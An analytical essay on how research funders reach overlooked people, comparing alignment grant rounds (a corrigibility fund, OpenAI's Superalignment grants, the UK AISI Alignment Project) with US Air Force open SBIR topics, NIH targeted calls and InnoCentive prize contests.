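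*How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* describes the applicants. Harms had an AI model estimate where each one came from. The model placed 43% in North America, 14% in Europe, 9% each in East and South Asia, and 8% in sub-Saharan Africa, mostly in Nigeria. About 85% were men. That is a wide spread of countries for a new fund with a narrow subject that had advertised mainly on two web forums, but it does not show that the able applicants were equally spread out. On a first reading, Harms found about a quarter of the applications promising.

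The applications were less varied in content. Many proposed to test whether today's chatbots could be made to resist correction, which Harms considered easy and not very interesting. Almost nobody proposed to do philosophical work, formalize corrigibility mathematically, or study how it might affect the welfare of the AI systems themselves. The largest prize he described went to a paper that formalizes corrigibility, so people who do that kind of work exist, but few of them applied. They may have already had funding, been busy, or never seen the announcement.

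Harms was aware that he might favour people he knew. He wrote that an applicant's track record told him more than the application did, but that relying on it creates a "streetlamp effect", where funders search only where it is easiest to look. Known people then get too much of the money and the field turns inward. He most wanted applications from relative outsiders who had shown an interest in corrigibility before the fund existed. That is a sensible guard against people who take up the subject only because funding is available. But the best proof of earlier interest is public writing, and his prizes could already reach people who had done some. Complete newcomers have a hard time with both the fund and the prizes because they have no such writing to show.

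Two features of the round probably helped such people a little. Harms replied to early drafts, and several of the eventual grantees had first sent him a proposal that he more or less turned down, then returned with a much better one. His replies gave outsiders some of the feedback that insiders get from discussing an idea with friends, though this helped only those bold enough to write again after a discouraging answer. He also asked an AI model, Claude, for a second opinion on 93 of the applications. Its opinions convinced him that about four applicants he had dismissed were promising, and changed his mind about roughly eight he had liked. These numbers are small, and nobody yet knows whether his second judgements were better than his first, but without a second opinion the four would not have been reconsidered.

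For the next round, Harms moved applications to Lightcone Commons, a platform where other funders can also read them, and advised many of the people he had rejected to apply there. A scout who has never met an applicant, and who reads neither LessWrong nor the Alignment Forum, can now find the proposal and contact the applicant, as they might after reading a published paper.

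## Open application rounds at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute

In December 2023, OpenAI offered alignment grants to people who had never worked on alignment. Its Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, launched the $10 million scheme with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers between $100,000 and $2 million, with a decision within four weeks of the closing date. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, listed first among the announcement's contributors, had co-written the Future Fund's report on its own open call.

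The scheme removed several obstacles that outsiders face. OpenAI's *Do you have any advice for my grant application?* asked for short, concrete applications. The company hoped to give students their computing money directly, so that their universities would not control how they spent it. Winners would join a Slack group with OpenAI researchers, who also planned to hold office hours. But even the smallest grant was large for someone who only wanted to try the field for a summer.

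These launch documents show whom OpenAI hoped to reach. Finding out whom it did reach would require a count of applicants and winners, with winners who were new to alignment counted separately. A scheme that welcomes beginners can still give most of its money to established laboratories, especially if reviewers have four weeks to choose and rely on applicants' records.

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship beyond its first year if it went well, but the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists no named successor to the team. The departures also removed some of the people grantees might have asked for advice. That would have hurt newcomers most, since people already in the field had others to ask.

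### Six weeks to apply

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. This was a lot of money for the field. The news site Transformer calculated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year.

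Applicants had until 10 September, twice as long as the Future Fund had allowed, although the period included August, when many European academics are away. The institute's partners helped publicise the call. Six days after it opened, Davidson (2025) announced it in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* to readers of CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The British government also listed it on its general grants website, where a statistician who had never read an alignment forum might find it while looking for funding.

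The institute also made it easier for such a person to think of a project. It sorted its research agenda into questions for particular disciplines and advised readers of *Our priority research areas* to skip to their own field. Economists and complexity theorists could see which parts of alignment were close to their own work, much as biologists had with the Future Fund's biosecurity topics. Applicants could also propose other topics. The US Air Force has compared allowing this freedom with setting the topics.

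According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the first form allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget. Applicants were also asked for links to their career history and their team's five most relevant research outputs. An academic could write this in a few days and submit it before the university had given all its approvals.

The institute received more than 800 applications and had planned to tell applicants the outcome a week after the deadline. 800 full-length forms contain nearly a million words, so a team of twenty reviewers would have had to read about 48,000 words each, not counting the linked papers.

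| Stage | Entered | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form | 800+ | 101 | 12.6% at most |
| Full application | 101 | 60 | 59% |
| Both stages | 800+ | 60 | 7.5% at most |

About 94% of the rejections came at the first stage, where reviewers had the least to read. An able outsider was therefore far more likely to be rejected on a 500-word problem statement than on a full proposal.

The 59% pass rate at the second stage was also partly due to late donations. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, an average of £450,000 for each of its 60 projects. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, enough for about 12 projects, and said its money would fund projects the institute had already vetted and would not affect how it chose them. A funder that copied the process with a fixed budget might therefore reject many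 proposals as good as the ones the institute accepted.

### The rules on employers and experience

Reviewers judged whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce something useful, and whether the team could deliver it. An application had to pass on all five counts, so a very good idea could not make up for a weak record. The institute invited applications from people "just beginning to explore" alignment, by which it meant people with research experience who were new to alignment. Asked whether career changers without much research experience could apply, it replied that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered work in the field.

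UK AISI also required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). Doctoral students could join a project but could not lead one unless their university employed them. This favours students in countries such as the Netherlands, where universities usually employ doctoral students, over those in Britain, where they usually do not. A postdoctoral researcher with one year left on a contract would also have trouble proposing an 18-month project. If a grantee moved to another university, the funding agreement ended.

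The institute gave independent researchers conflicting information about whether they could apply. The eligibility rules required an affiliation, and the form asked for the organisation's registration number. Four weeks before the deadline, after a webinar in August, the institute added that independent researchers were welcome and that it would usually pair them with an organisation to manage the grant. It put this answer at the end of a 23-page document, and elsewhere in that document it promised only to decide such matches case by case. Some independent researchers probably read the rules, concluded that they could not apply and never saw the correction.

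The institute normally paid monthly in arrears, after grantees had reported on their progress. For a £450,000 project lasting 18 months, the host would have to spend £25,000 in the first month and wait to be reimbursed. A university can manage that more easily than a new non-profit with no savings. The institute would consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. It would not pay for training, because it expected teams to already have the skills they needed.

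A government has good reasons for rules like these, because it has to account for public money and needs a legal body to hold responsible if a project fails. The rules restricted who could lead a project more than who could work on one. Collaborators could be students or outside consultants, and the host organisation could pay them from the grant. But to join this way, a self-taught engineer would need to know a professor who was applying, so access would still depend on contacts, which an open call should make less important.

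### Four weeks with a research sponsor

The institute gave each of the 101 shortlisted applicants a research sponsor, a specialist who helped turn the first form into a full application. This stage was scheduled to last four weeks, from 17 September to 15 October. Sponsors could help applicants narrow the question, improve the method, spot risks and match the budget to the work. They could also help explain how a result might eventually make an AI system safer, which a mathematician new to alignment may find difficult.

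A sponsor gives an outsider the feedback that insiders get from colleagues, and the funder can control how much time this takes. At ten hours per applicant, sponsoring the 101 would have taken about 1,000 hours, compared with 8,000 for everyone who applied.

But applicants met a sponsor only after passing the first stage. Sponsors therefore helped people who had a promising idea and an unfinished plan, but not those who could not make the idea look promising in 500 words. The roughly 700 people rejected at the first stage received no individual feedback, whereas people who sent early drafts to the Corrigibility Research Fund did.

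The sponsors also helped decide who reached the second stage, because the institute sent them the eligible first forms to review. The institute then kept the sponsors off the final panel so that they could not argue for proposals they had worked on. This protected the final choice of 60 from 101, but the sponsors' tastes could still affect the much more selective choice of 101 from 800.

It is hard to tell how much the sponsors improved applicants' chances. Reviewers already liked the shortlisted proposals best, and the extra £12 million would have raised the pass rate even if the sponsors had no effect. UK AISI had used sponsors before in its Challenge Fund, where it typically allowed two weeks for this stage. Neither scheme had a comparison group. The most informative trial would offer sponsors to a random half of the applicants who narrowly miss the shortlist. Reviewers would then judge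 all the revised proposals without knowing which half had help.

### How many winners were new to alignment

Announcements by the AI Security Institute, CIFAR (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*), Stanford University (Stanford MS&E, *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*) and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen (ELLIS Institute, 2026) describe ten of the 60 projects. The table below sorts the projects by their leaders' previous work. "Yes" means that at least one leader already ran an organisation or research group devoted to AI safety, or had received an alignment grant. "Related" means that at least one had published on a neighbouring subject, such as how AI agents cooperate or how to infer people's preferences from their choices.

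| Leaders | Subject | Earlier alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | AI whose reasoning people can inspect | Yes |
| Silverstein, Ganguli | Making training more predictable | Yes |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko, Geiping | Whether models notice that they are being tested | Yes |
| Jin | Game theory for groups of AI agents | Related |
| Van Roy | A mathematical model of misalignment | Related |
| Duchi, with Johari and Van Roy | Data needed to learn honest preferences | Related |
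| Bergemann, Morris | The economics of rules and information | None apparent |
| Kahn | Physics data for testing how AI learns | None apparent |
| Kong | Whether corrective training can be trusted | None apparent |
| Jiang | Estimating very rare failures | None apparent |

Three of the ten projects had a leader with earlier alignment work by the strict test, and six did by the looser one. If the other 50 projects were similar, between 18 and 36 of the 60 would have had such a leader. This estimate is rough, because four of the ten are CIFAR's Canadian projects and the institute picked its three examples to show the range of its grants. Even a random sample of ten would have a margin of error of nearly 30 percentage points either way. Still, the call clearly funded some people from outside the field.

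Some of them brought methods that alignment researchers had rarely used. Bergemann and Morris will study how developers can shape an AI system's behaviour by building it to forget, which they can't do with a human employee. Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, will estimate the rates of failures so rare that ordinary testing would never catch one. Brooks reports that statisticians have standard tools for this, but that people who evaluate language models seldom use them. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto, plans to generate data from simulated particle physics. Researchers know the true values behind the simulation, so they can check whether an AI has learned those values or only found a way to make good predictions.

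Even so, these people may not have been overlooked. Three of CIFAR's four projects went to holders of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which CIFAR supports, so it knew them well, though perhaps not as possible alignment researchers. Open Philanthropy had already funded Surya Ganguli's research on how AI models work internally, through an earlier scheme that also took applications. Everyone named in the ten projects held an established research post, and none was a student or an independent researcher, as one would expect from the institute's rules on employment and experience.

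### From 42 countries to eight

Applications came from 42 countries and the winners came from eight, according to the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The number of countries was likely to fall sharply even if reviewers were fair, because there were only 60 grants and many countries probably sent few applications.

Suppose, with invented figures, that eight countries sent 700 of the 800 applications and the other 34 sent about three each. If every application had the same 7.5% chance, about seven of those 34 countries would win at least one grant, making 15 winning countries. If the 34 had sent only one application each, two or three of them would win a grant. The small number of applications from most countries therefore explains much of the fall from applicant countries to winning countries, but it explains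 all of it only if a handful of countries sent nearly all the applications.

Success rates could also differ between countries without any reviewer being biased. Applicants in some places would have found it harder to meet the employment rules or pass the financial checks. Some partners may have wanted their money spent in their own countries; CIFAR's went to Canadian projects. Researchers in countries with few alignment specialists may also have written weaker proposals because they had few people to discuss them with. Biased reviewers would produce the same pattern. The institute could narrow down the causes by publishing how many applications from each country were eligible, shortlisted and funded.

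### The second round

When it announced the winners in February 2026, the institute promised to open applications for another round that summer. But by August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grant schemes.

An open call reaches more people when it repeats. Someone who hears of the first round in October can prepare for the next, and a rejected applicant can return with a better proposal. The institute had told applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds, and some of the roughly 740 it turned down may have spent months doing so. An academic scheme might take some of those proposals, but independent researchers could find it harder to enter.

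### Fellowships and computing credits

A funder can run an open call for much less than £27 million by paying for people's time or computing instead of whole projects. OpenAI (2026) pays for people's time through its Safety Fellowship, a pilot that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing and a mentor, and can work remotely or in a shared office in Berkeley. They must produce substantial work, such as a paper or a dataset.

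OpenAI valued research ability over specific credentials, which should help self-taught applicants. But it required references, and they may not know anyone who can vouch for their research. Applications were open for four weeks, and successful applicants could wait until late July for an answer, nearly three months after the deadline. That left about seven weeks before the fellowship began to arrange leave or find someone to cover a job, so a student could take up the fellowship more easily than a mid-career engineer could.

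The AI company Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training and adapting AI models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). It wants safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, including work on safeguards that survive further training. Credits probably cost the company less than their face value, especially if it has spare computing capacity, so it can afford to support more researchers it doesn't know than it could with cash.

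The credits don't cover living expenses, however, and are useful only for research that involves training models. An engineer with a salary, free evenings and an experiment under way could make good use of them, but an economist who wants a term away from teaching to work on a theory would still need a grant.

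## What the US Air Force learned by letting applicants choose the topic

The Alignment Project published a list of priority questions but also let applicants propose their own. Narrow questions make clear what a funder wants, but they exclude ideas the funder has not thought of. From 2018, in a programme that pays small firms to do research, the US Air Force ran competitions on set topics alongside competitions that let applicants choose the topic. Economists tracked the winners and losers of both.

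### Who chooses the problem

Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) in 1982. By 2018, eleven federal agencies were spending $3.1 billion a year through it. A firm first competes for a small award to show that its idea could work, then for a larger one to build a prototype. If the military wants to use the result, it has to sign a separate contract outside the programme.

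Before May 2018, the Air Force told firms what to propose, through conventional topics such as "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials." That month it added open topics, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. Any eligible small firm could apply under either kind of topic, so both were open calls, but they differed in who chose the problem. Officials hoped to attract start-ups and to rely less on "SBIR mills", firms that depend on repeated awards.

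*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2025) compared Air Force competitions that let applicants choose the topic with those that set it for them. Rathje worked for the Air Force, so the team was not fully independent, but it had the losing firms' scores, which the Air Force never makes public.

Several government evaluators scored each proposal separately on its technology, team and commercial prospects, using the same criteria for open and conventional topics. Winners received about $50,000 for three months' work on an open topic, or $150,000 for nine months on a conventional one. Open topics drew about 275 proposals each on average, compared with about 14 for conventional topics. Nearly half of the open-topic proposals won, compared with roughly one in six of the conventional ones.

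### New to the Air Force, but not to investors

Howell and colleagues concentrated on 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award.

| Before applying | Conventional topics | Open topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 12 years | 9 years |
| Average number of employees | 23 | 18 |
| In the San Francisco Bay Area, Boston or New York | 12% | 20% |
| In a county with an Air Force base | 21% | 17% |
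| Earlier defence contract | 16% | 11% |
| Earlier venture capital | 2% | 10% |
| Owned by a woman | 16% | 11% |
| Owned by a member of a minority | 17% | 13% |

The gap in age could easily be chance, and the evidence for a gap in size is weak. The differences in location, investment and defence experience are much clearer. Open topics drew more firms that were new to the military, but these firms were also more likely to be based in a technology hub and to have investors already. The Air Force may have overlooked Anduril, which makes military hardware and software, but venture capitalists had already backed it when it won its first government contract through an open topic in 2019. By 2023 it had at least $756 million in military contracts.

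The share of firms owned by women or minorities was lower under the open topics. An alignment funder that dropped its list of questions might similarly hear from more founders in San Francisco without hearing from more engineers in Lagos.

### Comparing firms near the funding line

Winners of a good competition should do better than losers even if the award is useless, because the judges picked stronger firms. Aevum, which designs rockets launched from drones, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract two months later, but it might have got the contract without the award.

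Howell and colleagues addressed this with a **regression discontinuity** design. Evaluators' scores ranked the firms, and the budget determined the cutoff for awards. Firms just above and just below the cutoff are probably about equally good, so if the winners later do much better than the losers, the award is the likely reason. The main analysis used all the firms but gave more weight to those near the cutoff. The economists also checked for signs that evaluators had pushed favourites over it. Firms did not bunch just above the cutoff, and none of 11 characteristics, such as earlier patents, changed abruptly there.

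In simplified form, they estimated:

*chance of a later success = β₁ × award + β₂ × award × open + adjustments for score, rank and topic*

Here *award* is 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser, and *open* is 1 for an open topic and 0 for a conventional one. The effect of winning a conventional topic is β₁, and the effect of winning an open topic is β₁ + β₂. β₁ was −8.6 percentage points and β₂ was 20.0, so winning an open topic raised a firm's chance of a later defence contract by 11.4 points.

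| Outcome by January 2023 | All firms in the sample | Effect of winning a conventional topic | Effect of winning an open topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 points | +11.4 points |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent drawing on unusually varied fields | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

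Winning an open topic made a firm more likely to sell to the military, raise money and patent something. Winning a conventional topic had none of these effects, and mainly made the firm more likely to win further SBIR awards. The comparison is between firms with similar scores, so good firms winning repeatedly doesn't fully explain the further awards. Winning may teach a firm how to write the next proposal, or pay for staff who only write proposals. When Howell and colleagues included every proposal in their data since 2003, the effect on further awards shrank to about 3 points.

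Nearly all the firms that applied to open topics in 2020 had won no Air Force SBIR award in the previous three years, compared with about 60% of applicants to conventional topics in 2019. But open topics were only two years old, so firms may not have had time to specialize in winning them.

The sizes of these effects are very uncertain. For defence contracts, the advantage of open over conventional topics could be from about 1 to 39 points. The sample also includes only six open topics, which makes ordinary margins of error less reliable. The economists therefore used another method, on firms within two places of the line, to estimate how often chance alone would produce so large a gap. They got about 7% for contracts and about 1% or less for investment and patents.

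SBTC (2022), a small-business trade group that favoured the traditional programme, objected that an earlier draft of the study had not compared the two programmes. The final version compares them directly, but it measures what happened to each firm rather than to the technology it proposed, so some of the later contracts may have been for other work.

### The same firms with a different question

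Open topics seem to have done better for reasons beyond attracting better-suited firms, because the results hardly changed when Howell and colleagues adjusted for each firm's age, size and technology. If better-suited firms were the whole explanation, a funder could keep its list of questions and simply advertise in new places. The advantage in venture capital came mostly from young firms, but the advantage in defence contracts was clearest among older and larger ones.

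The economists also looked at 507 firms that had applied to conventional topics before 2018 and later applied to an open one. Among these firms, winning an open topic raised the chance of getting a defence contract by about 16 percentage points and a patent by about 11. They already knew how to apply to conventional topics, but may have had a more useful idea that didn't fit any of them.

Conventional topics also varied in how much freedom they left applicants. Howell and colleagues used software to measure how much the proposals under each topic differed, and treated the most varied third of topics as less specific. Both groups of topics attracted very similar firms, but the effect of winning on later patents was about 7 points higher under the less specific topics, or 6 after adjusting for the firms' characteristics. The measure is indirect, since proposals can also vary because applicants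 misunderstand a topic. Still, the result suggests that a funder could gain something by making its questions less specific without abandoning them. The US Department of Energy already does this, with SBIR topics as broad as solar hardware and software. In earlier work, Howell found that the department's awards had large benefits, mostly for firms new to the programme.

### What it costs to move a scientist

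A funder with a particular problem in mind may prefer to pay people to work on it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used NIH records to estimate what that costs. Most NIH applicants choose their own subject, but the agency also sets money aside for targeted calls, such as one for new technology to study the microbes in the human body.

Myers took about 140,000 scientists who could have answered these calls and looked at who did. This gave 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and the scientist applied in about one pair in 1,800. Software rated a call's aims as similar to a scientist's earlier papers if both often used the same rare terms. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying changed with this similarity and with the money on offer, allowing for how much competition a scientist would expect.

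A call's similarity to a scientist's past work affected the chance of an application far more than the money on offer. In one version of the model, a call one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) closer to a scientist's past work raised that chance by 17.5 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by about 4 in 10,000. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A narrowly worded open call may therefore get most of its applications from people already working on the subject, much as an invitation would.

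The NIH would have had to offer about four times as much money to shift a scientist's subject by one standard deviation. Myers put this at an extra $1 million a year in an early draft, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The resulting change of subject is small. In Myers's example, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project. Working on a DNA vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away, and most people outside virology would struggle to see why it should cost four times as much.

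The fourfold figure refers to expected money, the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. A 20% chance of a $200,000 grant is worth $40,000 on average. A funder could quadruple that by offering $800,000 with the same chance, or $400,000 with a 40% chance. The better odds may appeal more to a scientist who can't spare a month for a losing proposal.

Equipment is part of what makes changing fields difficult, since a single machine in a biomedical laboratory can cost more than $100,000. A mathematician who turns to alignment has less to replace, but still has to learn a new literature and may lose standing in the old field. An 18-month grant doesn't make up for the years of fewer citations that can follow. *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* (Times Higher Education, 2025) describes a study of more than 25 million papers, in which economists found that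 the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had.

Targeted calls may still be worth the extra cost, because Myers found that they attracted more productive scientists. But new investigators, the NIH's term for people who have not yet won one of its major grants, made up 20% of applicants in the targeted competitions, compared with 26% in the ordinary ones. A funder looking for overlooked researchers would care about that difference more than the NIH might.

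### Open topics in alignment

A firm that entered an open topic could adapt something it was already building for private customers, and a small award was worth winning because a much larger military contract might follow. Some alignment researchers also start with work they can adapt. The statistician Bei Jiang, for example, is applying existing methods for estimating rare events to AI. But these researchers have no military buyer, and can usually hope for another grant at most. Small grants with a free choice of topic may therefore do less for them than they did for firms.

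Success is also harder to measure in alignment. People outside the programme decide whether to grant contracts, investments and patents, and economists can count these within a few years. An alignment paper can be widely cited without making any AI system safer. Adoption of its method by an AI company would be better evidence, but companies often keep this private.

An alignment funder could still compare applicants just above and just below its funding line, as Parker Whitfill suggested to the Future Fund, but a precise estimate would take years and several funding rounds. If one round had 30 people in each group, and about half of them were still working on alignment three years later, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 25 percentage points either way. Pooling four such rounds would halve that margin.

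The most awkward problem with an open topic is relabelling. If changing research direction is hard and rewriting an abstract takes an afternoon, many applicants will describe the research they already planned as alignment. Such research can still be useful. The Air Force wanted firms to bring it existing technology, and an old statistical method may be exactly what alignment needs. But the funder wastes its money when a project's only connection to alignment is the new description.

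The Air Force had a partial safeguard, because open-topic winners were supposed to work with someone in the service who might buy the result. An alignment funder could ask applicants to name a team that would use their results. But outsiders are the least likely to know such a team, so the funder would have to introduce them to one, perhaps through research sponsors like the Alignment Project's.

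Free choice doesn't guarantee variety either. Applicants to the Corrigibility Research Fund could choose their approach, but many proposed much the same tests of chatbots. Thomas Insel, as director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said one reason for targeted calls was to open up neglected fields. A funder that knows which piece is missing has good reason to ask for it and pay more for it, and a contest can go further by stating the problem precisely. When the funder doesn't know what is missing, the Air Force's results are a reason to let applicants choose the topic for at least part of the money.

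## Who wins open problem contests on InnoCentive and TopCoder

A funder that can state its problem precisely doesn't need to know who might solve it. It can use **broadcast search**, which means publishing the problem to a large crowd and letting anyone who wants to try solving it. The British Parliament did this in 1714, when it offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, expected the answer to come from astronomy, but John Harrison, a carpenter who built clocks, came up with the method that worked.

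In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied InnoCentive to find out whether winners like Harrison are common. The website grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly in 2001. Companies post research problems there and offer a prize for each. InnoCentive's staff help them describe the problem in two or three pages that scientists in other fields can follow. Anyone can register, and solvers receive a weekly email listing new problems. Scientists at the company that posted the problem judge the entries without knowing who wrote them, and the company pays only if an entry meets the criteria it set in advance.

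Between June 2001 and January 2005, 26 firms posted 166 problems, with prizes averaging about $30,000. The firms' own scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of them, in some cases for years. On average, 241 people read the full statement of each problem and 10 entered. Entrants solved 49 of the problems, about 30%.

### People the usual contacts had missed

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
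|---|---|---|
| Registered with InnoCentive | up to 80,000 | |
| Read at least one full problem | 14,659 | about 18% |
| Entered at least one contest | 993 | 7% |
| Won at least once | 59 | 6% |

The firms that posted problems had generally tried their own staff first, and some had also asked outside experts. Few alignment funders have evidence this good that they found overlooked people. One company could not explain an odd result in a drug study, even after consulting leading toxicologists. After it posted the problem, a scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography, which works out the shapes of proteins, solved it within weeks using methods common in her field. Another company wanted a way to deliver a food-grade polymer. Four people won with different solutions: an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin,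 and an industrial scientist.

Still, nobody knows how the firms would have fared if they had spent the same money on consultants from other fields. Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier paper on the same contests, *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (2007), that they had no basis for comparing broadcast search with ordinary laboratory work.

The firms also wanted solutions, whereas an alignment funder usually wants people who will keep working on the subject. Winners handed over the rights to their solution and went back to their own work, and nearly nine in ten won only once. A funder that copied InnoCentive would need to offer winners something afterwards, such as a grant or a job, or it could find able researchers and then lose them.

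### Mostly experts from nearby fields

Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed everyone who had entered to find out whether being an outsider helped people win. Of these, 320 people gave complete answers, including 39 winners. Each rated how far the problem was from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside it) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it).

Simply comparing winners with losers could mislead, because entrants are not a random sample of the people who read a problem. Outsiders may enter only when they are unusually sure of their answer, for example. The economists therefore used a model with two stages:

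*chance of entering = f(prize, need for laboratory work, match with interests, problems read before, gender, ethnicity)*

*chance of winning once entered = g(distance, gender, familiarity, hours spent, range of interests, match with interests, correction)*

The first stage estimated which of 12,786 readers would enter. The second stage corrects for unmeasured traits, such as confidence, that might affect both entering and winning. This correction is imperfect, partly because the model counted only the 320 people who answered the survey as entrants, so the first stage mixes the decision to enter a contest with the decision to answer the survey.

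Each step away from a solver's own field raised the chance of winning by about 3% (apparently percentage points), but this result is weak. The survey did not ask about teammates' expertise, so Jeppesen and Lakhani repeated the analysis without the 36 people who had worked in teams. The estimate hardly changed, but with fewer people the probability of seeing such a pattern by chance rose from about 5% to 11%.

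The entrants were not very far outside their fields, with an average rating of 2.9. The published correlations imply that winners averaged about 3.3 and losers about 2.8, so even the average winner placed the problem just inside the boundary of their expertise. About 65% of the entrants surveyed had doctorates. Nearly three-quarters of the winners had adapted solutions that they or others had already developed, and about a quarter had started from nothing.

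An outsider who wins on InnoCentive is therefore usually a trained scientist with a method that another field needs. In alignment, a statistician who already knows how to estimate rare failures fits that description better than a self-taught engineer does. Jeppesen and Lakhani warned against assuming that experts from the most distant fields would do best. They suspected that success rises with distance from the problem's field up to a point and then falls, and that people beyond that point had correctly judged their chances to be poor and stayed out.

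Outsiders may also have benefited from working on problems that insiders had already attempted. A firm that has spent years on a problem has already tried what insiders would suggest, so the entries that still look promising tend to come from outsiders. This advantage should be smaller for a new alignment problem that specialists have hardly attempted.

Acar and van den Ende (2016) did not find the same benefit from distance in a later study of InnoCentive, *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity*, which surveyed people who had entered contests between 2009 and 2012. Among 230 respondents whose contests had produced a winner, distance on its own had no clear effect on the odds of winning. The best estimate was a 1% decrease, with a margin of error from a 24% decrease to a 29% increase, so a modest benefit is still possible.

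Distance did seem to matter in combination with how people worked. Outsiders and insiders both did best when they put in many hours, but outsiders did best drawing on a narrow range of knowledge and insiders did best searching widely. Acar and van den Ende had predicted this pattern, which makes it more believable, but it depends on a three-way interaction in a small sample and on solvers' own accounts of how they had worked. The link between long hours and winning is more dependable. Jeppesen and Lakhani found it too, with winners reporting 112 hours on average and losers 33.

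### Women entered less often

Jeppesen and Lakhani used software to infer readers' gender from their names. Their figures give roughly these numbers:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Read a problem | 1,995 | 10,791 |
| Entered | 113 (5.7%) | 880 (8.2%) |
| Won | 9 (8.0% of entrants) | 50 (5.7% of entrants) |
| Winners per 1,000 readers | 4.5 | 4.6 |

In the two-stage model, being a woman raised an entrant's chance of winning by 23%, a much stronger result than the one for distance. But the estimate relies on survey answers from only seven women who won. Among all 993 entrants, the gap between women's and men's win rates was about two percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. The safest reading is that women who entered did at least as well as men.

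Jeppesen and Lakhani offered several explanations for women's success. Women the scientific establishment had kept at its edges might see problems differently. Able women might also have had fewer good outlets for their talent than able men, who were busy in senior jobs. Or women may have entered only when they were very confident of their answer.

If confidence explains why women entered less often than men, its effect on the number of female winners depends on who stayed out. If women had entered at the same rate as men and won as often as the women who did enter, there would have been about 13 female winners instead of nine. If the women who stayed out were right that they would lose, there would still have been nine. Female and male readers won equally often, which fits the second possibility, but the numbers are too small to rule out the first.

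It is also unclear whether competition put women off. Boudreau and Kaushik (2022), in *Gender Differences in Response to Competitive Organization*, invited nearly 98,000 American graduates to help develop a technology product, and randomly varied whether the invitation stressed competing or collaborating with other participants. Outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, stressing competition cut women's participation by 27% relative to men's. Within those fields, they detected no difference in how women and men responded.

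Most of InnoCentive's solvers were scientists, so something other than a dislike of competition may explain why fewer women entered. They may have had less free time, for instance, or less access to a laboratory. The experiment suggests that an alignment contest aimed at mathematicians need not put off women more than men, but one aimed at philosophers or lawyers might. Boudreau and Kaushik also found more striking differences among women, and among men, than between the two groups overall. A funder that offers both a contest and a collaborative project could therefore reach more people of either sex.

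### Why able people stay out

Larger prizes went with fewer entries on InnoCentive, probably because firms offered more for harder problems, particularly those that required a working sample or a tested procedure instead of a written proposal. Requiring laboratory work reduced entries even after controlling for prize size. An alignment contest that requires experiments on large models could similarly exclude people who cannot afford the computing.

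Solvers are also harder to attract when a problem is far from their own work. Ihl, Kleer and Reerink, in *Distance Dilemma in Innovation Crowdsourcing*, showed scientists randomly chosen requests for proposals in nanotechnology, some close to their own work and some far from it. The scientists gave the distant ones less attention, wanted more money to enter, and wanted the right to license their invention to others. Similarly, Myers found that scientists seeking research grants mostly applied to calls close to their existing work. Sending a problem to people in another field may not be enough unless somebody also explains why their methods could help.

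Fear that a company will use an idea without paying for it may also deter people from entering. *Understanding Fear of Opportunism in Global Prize-Based Science Contests* (Acar and van den Ende, 2015) surveyed 630 InnoCentive entrants and found that about half worried little about this and 16% worried a lot. The survey missed anyone too worried to enter, so the fear is probably more common among people who stayed out. Alignment researchers often publish their ideas anyway, but an unknown researcher may worry about who gets the credit.

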